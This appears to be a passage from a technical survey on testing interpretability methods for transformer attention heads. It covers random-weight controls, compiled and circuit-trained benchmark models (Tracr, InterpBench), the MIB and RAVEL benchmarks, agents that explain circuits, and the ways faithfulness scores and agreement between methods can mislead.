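Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly accepted the numbers but disputed their interpretation. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that features responding to a single token are the easiest to describe, so a random model full of them will get a high interpretability score. Commenters also noted that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone.

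These replies fit Heap and colleagues' own finding about single tokens. They give reasons to trust the features but not the scores, because a researcher who sees only an average score cannot tell which kind of feature produced it.

Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Chanin provides independent support for blaming the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the measures in SAEBench, a standard test suite. Even the most reliable measure, a form of sparse probing, separated variants of the same type of autoencoder poorly. Tests this insensitive would produce small gaps between trained and frozen versions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering a model, but this claim is about control and does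 not make reconstruction scores more informative.

### What carries over to heads

The numbers from these experiments do not apply to SOMP's reconstructions of head outputs. The experiments reconstructed the residual stream, which contains the outputs of many heads and MLPs, and an autoencoder can choose different directions for every token. SOMP chooses one set of tokens for all prompts, so it has much less freedom to fit a head's output by chance. Its dictionary is also fixed in advance, and each row belongs to a known token, whereas a random direction in a frozen decoder has no meaning.

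Many sets of vectors can reconstruct the same outputs, so a researcher who finds that country names explain 0.30 of a head's variance should also try nationalities, capital cities and languages. If nationalities explain 0.29, the reconstruction gives almost no reason to call it a country head rather than a nationality head, even if both scores are far above the floor. The researcher would have to choose between the labels by measuring the head's effect on the answers.

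The two random controls have equivalents for heads. The rotated word list corresponds to the frozen decoder, since it tests how well meaningless directions would do. For the random model, the most useful version keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices and redraws all the other weights at random. The researcher then runs SOMP with the country list on all 1,024 heads of each model and compares the two models' top scores. Comparing a selected head with the average random head would be unfair, because the highest of 1,024 scores is well above the average.

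This second control works only for scores that describe activations. Ablation and loss tests need a model that can do the task, and Heap and colleagues note that a randomised model's loss is very poor with either the original activations or the reconstructions.

Their result applies most directly to methods that train autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small. Repeating that analysis on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights would show how many heads appear to have a clear function in a model that has learned nothing.

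## Testing methods where part of the answer is known

Researchers can also test a method on cases where they already know part of the answer. They can build a small model around a mechanism they chose, or check whether the method finds heads that earlier papers described. Several benchmarks provide such tests, but they don't cover most of the claims papers make about heads.

### Programs compiled into transformers

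*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, which has two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation picks out positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

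One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An elementwise operation marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and a select-aggregate operation averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler then works in six steps.

1. Trace the program into a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
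3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into a head, where the selection becomes the QK circuit and the averaging becomes the OV circuit.
4. Assign these parts to layers in an order that respects the graph.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The model for the running fraction has a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. One MLP writes the marks, one head writes the fraction, and the remaining layers do nothing. A researcher therefore knows which head a method should find and exactly what that head writes.

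Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and no two variables share a direction. The separate directions especially disadvantage methods that interpret heads through the unembedding matrix. In a program that sorts numbers, the first attention layer helps count how many tokens are smaller than each token, and the second moves each token to its place. Only the second layer writes in directions that the unembedding matrix reads, so the Logit Lens would give the first a score of zero. Missing early heads is a real weakness of the Logit Lens, but compiled models exaggerate it.

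Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It had apparently switched to a different encoding of each token's target position. Even after this limited training, the program no longer reliably described the model.

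### Models trained to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary-looking transformers while forcing them to implement a known mechanism. They start with a compiled model $P$ and a new transformer $T$ with more heads. They assign each head of $P$ to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of $T$, and the remaining heads of $T$ are outside the circuit.

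Training then relies on swapping activations between inputs. Let $T_{v \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the output of $T$ on input $b$ when component $v$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. Training minimises three losses:

$$\text{Loss}\big(P_{v \leftarrow s}(b),\, T_{\Pi(v) \leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\, T_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\, T(b)\big).$$

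Here $\Pi(v)$ is the part of $T$ assigned to $v$, $u$ is any component outside the circuit, and $y_b$ is the correct output. The first loss makes a swap inside the circuit have the same effect in both models. The second penalises any change in the output after a swap outside the circuit, and the third keeps the model accurate without swaps.

Suppose $T$ learns the running fraction and we run it on "aaac", where the answer is 0 at every position. If we replace the output of the circuit's head with its output on "xxxx", the answer should become 1, because the program would give 1. If we do the same to any other head, the answer should stay at 0.

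An earlier training method used only the first and third losses. Gupta and colleagues show that this method leaves heads outside the circuit with large effects on the output, so the circuit treated as the known answer was wrong. Adding the second loss removed these effects when they swapped activations between inputs or replaced them with averages. Some components outside the circuit still affected the output under zero ablation, because the second loss allows them to add a constant, which zeroing removes. Researchers scoring methods on these models should therefore avoid zero ablation.

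The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified John-and-Mary circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models.

### Scoring a ranking against the true heads

When the circuit's heads are known, precision is the share of selected heads that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's heads that the method selected. Suppose a model has 4 layers of 4 heads, the circuit uses 3 of the 16, and a method ranks those three 1st, 2nd and 6th.

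| Heads selected | True heads among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The AUROC doesn't require a cut-off. Pairing each of the 3 true heads with each of the 13 other heads gives 39 pairs. The method ranks the true head higher in 36 of them, so its AUROC is 36/39, or about 0.92.

A result from a single small model is weak evidence, because three heads drawn at random would include at least two of the true ones about 7 per cent of the time. The researcher therefore needs to average over many models. InterpBench has many models, but their circuits contain few attention heads. A later project, described below, annotated 84 of these circuits and counted 120 MLPs but only 43 attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits contain no attention head. In the John-and-Mary model, each part of the circuit corresponds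 to a whole layer of four heads, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a method picks the right head within a layer.

Methods based on word lists are also harder to apply here because the models handle small sets of symbols, and some output a number instead of a token. For models that choose among symbols, a researcher could give SOMP and the Logit Lens the possible answers as a word list. Models that output a number have no vocabulary rows for these methods to use.

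### What may not carry over

A method that works on these models may not work on a language model. The models are tiny, and each performs only one task, so no head has a second function that could hide the first. They also lack the backup heads that complicate ablation in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap inside the circuit had the effect the program predicted. A backup head that restored the original answer after a swap would have made a model fail that check.

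Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar for a method, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not work on the largest language models. The InterpBench results give some reason to doubt this. ACDC beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), and the gradient-based EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG, a version of EAP that combines several gradients, did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. EAP may therefore have done poorly because of how they trained the models.

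### Rediscovering published heads

Another option is to test a method on a real model by checking whether it finds heads that researchers have already described, such as the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. This avoids artificial models, but it judges the method against published findings rather than ground truth.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined how reliable published circuit explanations are as an answer key. They gave an agent built from Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits to explain. The agent could read activations with the Logit Lens, patch activations, look at attention patterns and write new test prompts. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received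 a fixed set of results and answered in one go.

Some mismatches were due to errors in the reference labels. An earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, both systems found several heads that did not consistently match their published descriptions.

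Some matches were equally suspect. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the John-and-Mary circuit without giving it any data, it listed the individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation without running any experiments.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy barely changed until more than about 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. The fall shows that memory cannot explain all of its accuracy. Before the fall, the agent may have either relied on memory or found the real pattern despite the shuffled results.

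A method such as SOMP has no memory of published results, but its developers may adjust it until it returns the name movers, in which case rediscovering them is no longer a test. Published lists of heads also tend to be incomplete, because researchers stop looking once they can explain the behaviour. Low precision against such a list is therefore easier to excuse than low recall, since the method may simply have found real heads that the list lacks, as may be the case for the 25 extra heads from MAPS.

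Published circuits are also more reliable answer keys for some tasks than for others. Geng and colleagues kept only the published circuit for each of four tasks and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, for the year task, a valid answer. The circuits scored 99 per cent or more on the John-and-Mary and year tasks, 88 per cent on acronyms, and only 34 per cent on completing the documentation of Python functions. On the Python task, circuits of the same size from two automatic methods scored slightly higher, averaging 36 and 37 per cent. Grading those methods against the published circuit would have penalised them for finding circuits that were at least as good. Induction heads are a safer choice because a researcher can rerun the repeated-token test on the model being studied instead of relying on a published list of heads.

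#### Swapping heads instead of trusting labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately and measure how much the predicted probabilities change each time. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads. They then score, from −1 to 1, how much closer heads are to those with the same label than to those with other labels.

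For the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. For a task about coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, so even experts' labels may not correspond to clearly separate functions.

When two methods select different heads, the measure could show whether those heads are interchangeable. But two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. The researcher should first check that ablating each head affects the output, either alone or after the other has been ablated.

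### The two tracks of MIB

*MIB* is the broadest attempt at a common benchmark. It uses four main tasks: the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small InterpBench-style model whose circuit is known. Each prompt comes with fixed altered versions, and a private test set limits overfitting.

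The first track tests methods that find circuits. It keeps a circuit $C$, replaces everything outside it with activations from the altered prompt, and computes

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections.

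The CPR metric is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, and rewards methods that find components that help the task. The CMD metric is the area between that curve and 1, and rewards circuits that behave like the full model. If $f$ were 1.2 at nearly every size, CPR would be about 1.2, which looks excellent, but CMD would be about 0.2 because the circuits overshoot the full model. For the model with a known circuit, the benchmark reports AUROC over connections.

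The table gives some of the results for the John-and-Mary task. Lower is better for CMD and higher is better for AUROC.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Gradient scores for whole components (NAP-IG) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
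| Information flow routes, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best overall across tasks and models. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 Small but the worst on the model with a known circuit, where it did worse than random scores. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have suffered from using fewer examples, because it is slow. Its failure on the known circuit did not predict failure on GPT-2 Small. But CMD measures behaviour, so exact patching could also have found the wrong connections in GPT-2 Small without the score showing it.

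Methods that score whole components do poorly partly because of how circuit size is measured. Including a head counts as including all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of whole heads can't be as small as one made of selected connections. A low rank for such a method is therefore not good evidence that it picks the wrong heads.

The metrics also give little weight to small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of all connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1 per cent of connections or below and everything at 2 per cent or above would have a CMD of about 0.01, as good as the best methods in the table. A comparison of 8 heads out of 1,024, or 0.8 per cent of heads, falls in the range that has almost no effect on the score.

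#### Locating variables

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the carry is 1. The method proposes where the model stores the carry, and the benchmark replaces that part of the activation with the same part from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the location is right, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

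Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions using the hypothesised variable as supervision, generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector. No method gave convincing evidence of a carried digit in Gemma-2, and the evidence in Llama-3.1 was weak.

Only the John-and-Mary part of this track concerns individual heads. Wang and colleagues identified four heads in GPT-2 Small that steer attention away from the repeated name, and this part tests which of them carry the name's position and which carry its identity. The best match using whole heads assigned 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 to position and 8.10 to identity. Assigning directions within the heads instead reduced the error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. Labeling each whole head with a single job is therefore only an approximation,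 even in this heavily studied circuit.

| Claim about heads | Does MIB test it? |
|---|---|
| These connections between heads and MLPs are enough for the task | Yes, in the first track |
| These whole heads are enough for the task | Only if the circuit includes all their outgoing connections |
| These heads carry the position or identity of the repeated name | Yes, for four heads of GPT-2 Small |
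| Removing these 8 heads harms the task | No, because the first track removes everything outside the circuit |
| These heads matter more for country names than for other concepts | No |
| This head writes the names of months | No |
| Another head takes over when this one is missing | No |

### RAVEL and the country of a city

*RAVEL* (2024) comes closer to the running example, because it tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country. Swapping the part of the activation that stores the country should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the city's language. The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, and a version of DAS trained on several attributes at once did best.

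MIB includes a set of RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. On Gemma-2, DAS reached 67 per cent for the country in the best layer, while swapping the whole activation vector reached 57 per cent. Half of the questions are about a different attribute, so their answers should not change, and a swap with no effect would be right about half the time. Isolating the country therefore seems difficult.

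These tests use the residual stream, so they do not rank heads. But a researcher could adapt them by swapping the outputs of each method's top 8 country heads between prompts about Paris and Tokyo. If the model then gave Japan as the country Paris is in but still gave French as the city's language, the heads would pass a strict test of specificity.

### A benchmark for agents that explain circuits

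In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can explain components when nobody has published the answer. They wrote descriptions of 163 components in 84 InterpBench models, using the models' underlying programs as the answer key. They left out the John-and-Mary task because a language model might remember it. Each component also has one of five tags, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines values from several positions.

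Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and tries again if the test fails. They ran it with four language models and gave each written description the lower of two automatic judges' marks.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
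| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark's 32 aggregators and 11 routers add up to its 43 attention heads, and the components with the other three tags add up to its 120 MLPs. If the tags do divide this way, calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" would be right 64 per cent of the time without any experiment. Qwen's score of 67 per cent is only three points higher. The scores for the descriptions are more informative, and even the best model got little more than half of the available marks.

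According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was broken. The benchmark gives the agent the circuit from the start, so it tests descriptions of heads but does not test how well a method can find them.

### High scores for the wrong circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they rely on when they have no answer key. Geng and colleagues swapped some of the connections in known and published circuits for others, producing rival circuits of equal size. They then checked whether circuits that gave the full model's answers less often on new prompts still scored better on their usual measure, the match in output probabilities.

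The score could rank a badly damaged circuit above the true one. On one InterpBench model, under zero ablation, it ranked the altered circuit higher in 72 per cent of comparisons. In those comparisons, the altered circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the true circuit did. With activations from other prompts as replacements instead of zeros, the score ranked the altered circuit higher in only 1 per cent of comparisons on this model, and in at most 9 per cent on the other nine models.

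Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining components unusual inputs, and some circuits perform better on those inputs than others. To test this, they picked 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the normal signals from outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and the corrections also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the inputs to about 5 per cent of the eligible components was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and looked only for ones that fixed a wrong ranking, so the test does not show how often the same procedure would make a correct ranking wrong.

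This matters most for tests that remove all but the selected heads. Removing only the top 8 heads leaves nearly all of the model's normal signals in place, so it should distort the results less, though Geng and colleagues did not test this.

Matching the full model's answers does not identify the mechanism either. On all ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers at least as often on average as the true circuit did. Different random seeds gave 25 to 30 distinct circuits per model, so at most one per model could be the true circuit, though many may differ from it only in unimportant connections. But a researcher who judged by behaviour alone would have no reason to prefer the true circuit. Geng and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that the scores measure behaviour inaccurately, and do not claim to have measured how often methods find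 the right mechanism.

### When methods agree

When the correct heads are unknown, agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they selected the right ones if the methods tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 20 of 1,024 heads matter, and that a method selects half of those 20 and 1 per cent of the rest. It selects about 10 right heads and 10 wrong ones, so a selected head has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If a second method has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, the two lists will share, on average, about 5 right heads and 0.1 wrong ones. A head on both lists is then about 98 per cent likely to be right.

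If a shared assumption leads the second method to also select half of the first method's wrong heads, the overlap contains 5 right heads and 5 wrong ones. A head that both methods select is then no more likely to be right than any other head the first method selected.

SOMP, the Logit Lens and Logit-Contribution Scoring all read heads through the unembedding matrix. If a head writes strongly towards country names but later layers cancel its contribution, all three may rank the head highly. If an early head passes on a country in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode, all three may miss the head. Their agreement confirms that a head writes towards certain tokens, so it helps describe the head but adds little to a claim that the model needs it.

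Geng and colleagues found a similar problem with scores. They scored circuits by the match between output probabilities, by a logit difference and by a difference in probability. Among circuits found by automatic methods, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 8 per cent of comparisons on the published tasks and 7 per cent on InterpBench. All three scores came from the same runs with the same replaced signals, so the same distortion could affect all of them.

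Agreement between SOMP and activation patching is stronger evidence, because patching measures a change in the model's output and can detect heads that act through later layers. The two methods should use different prompts, since a quirk in one shared sample could skew both results. Researchers can estimate how strong this evidence is by running both methods on InterpBench models and comparing the share of true heads in the overlap with the share in each method's list alone. With only 43 heads across 84 circuits, the estimate would be rough, but it would show whether the two methods tend to make the same mistakes.
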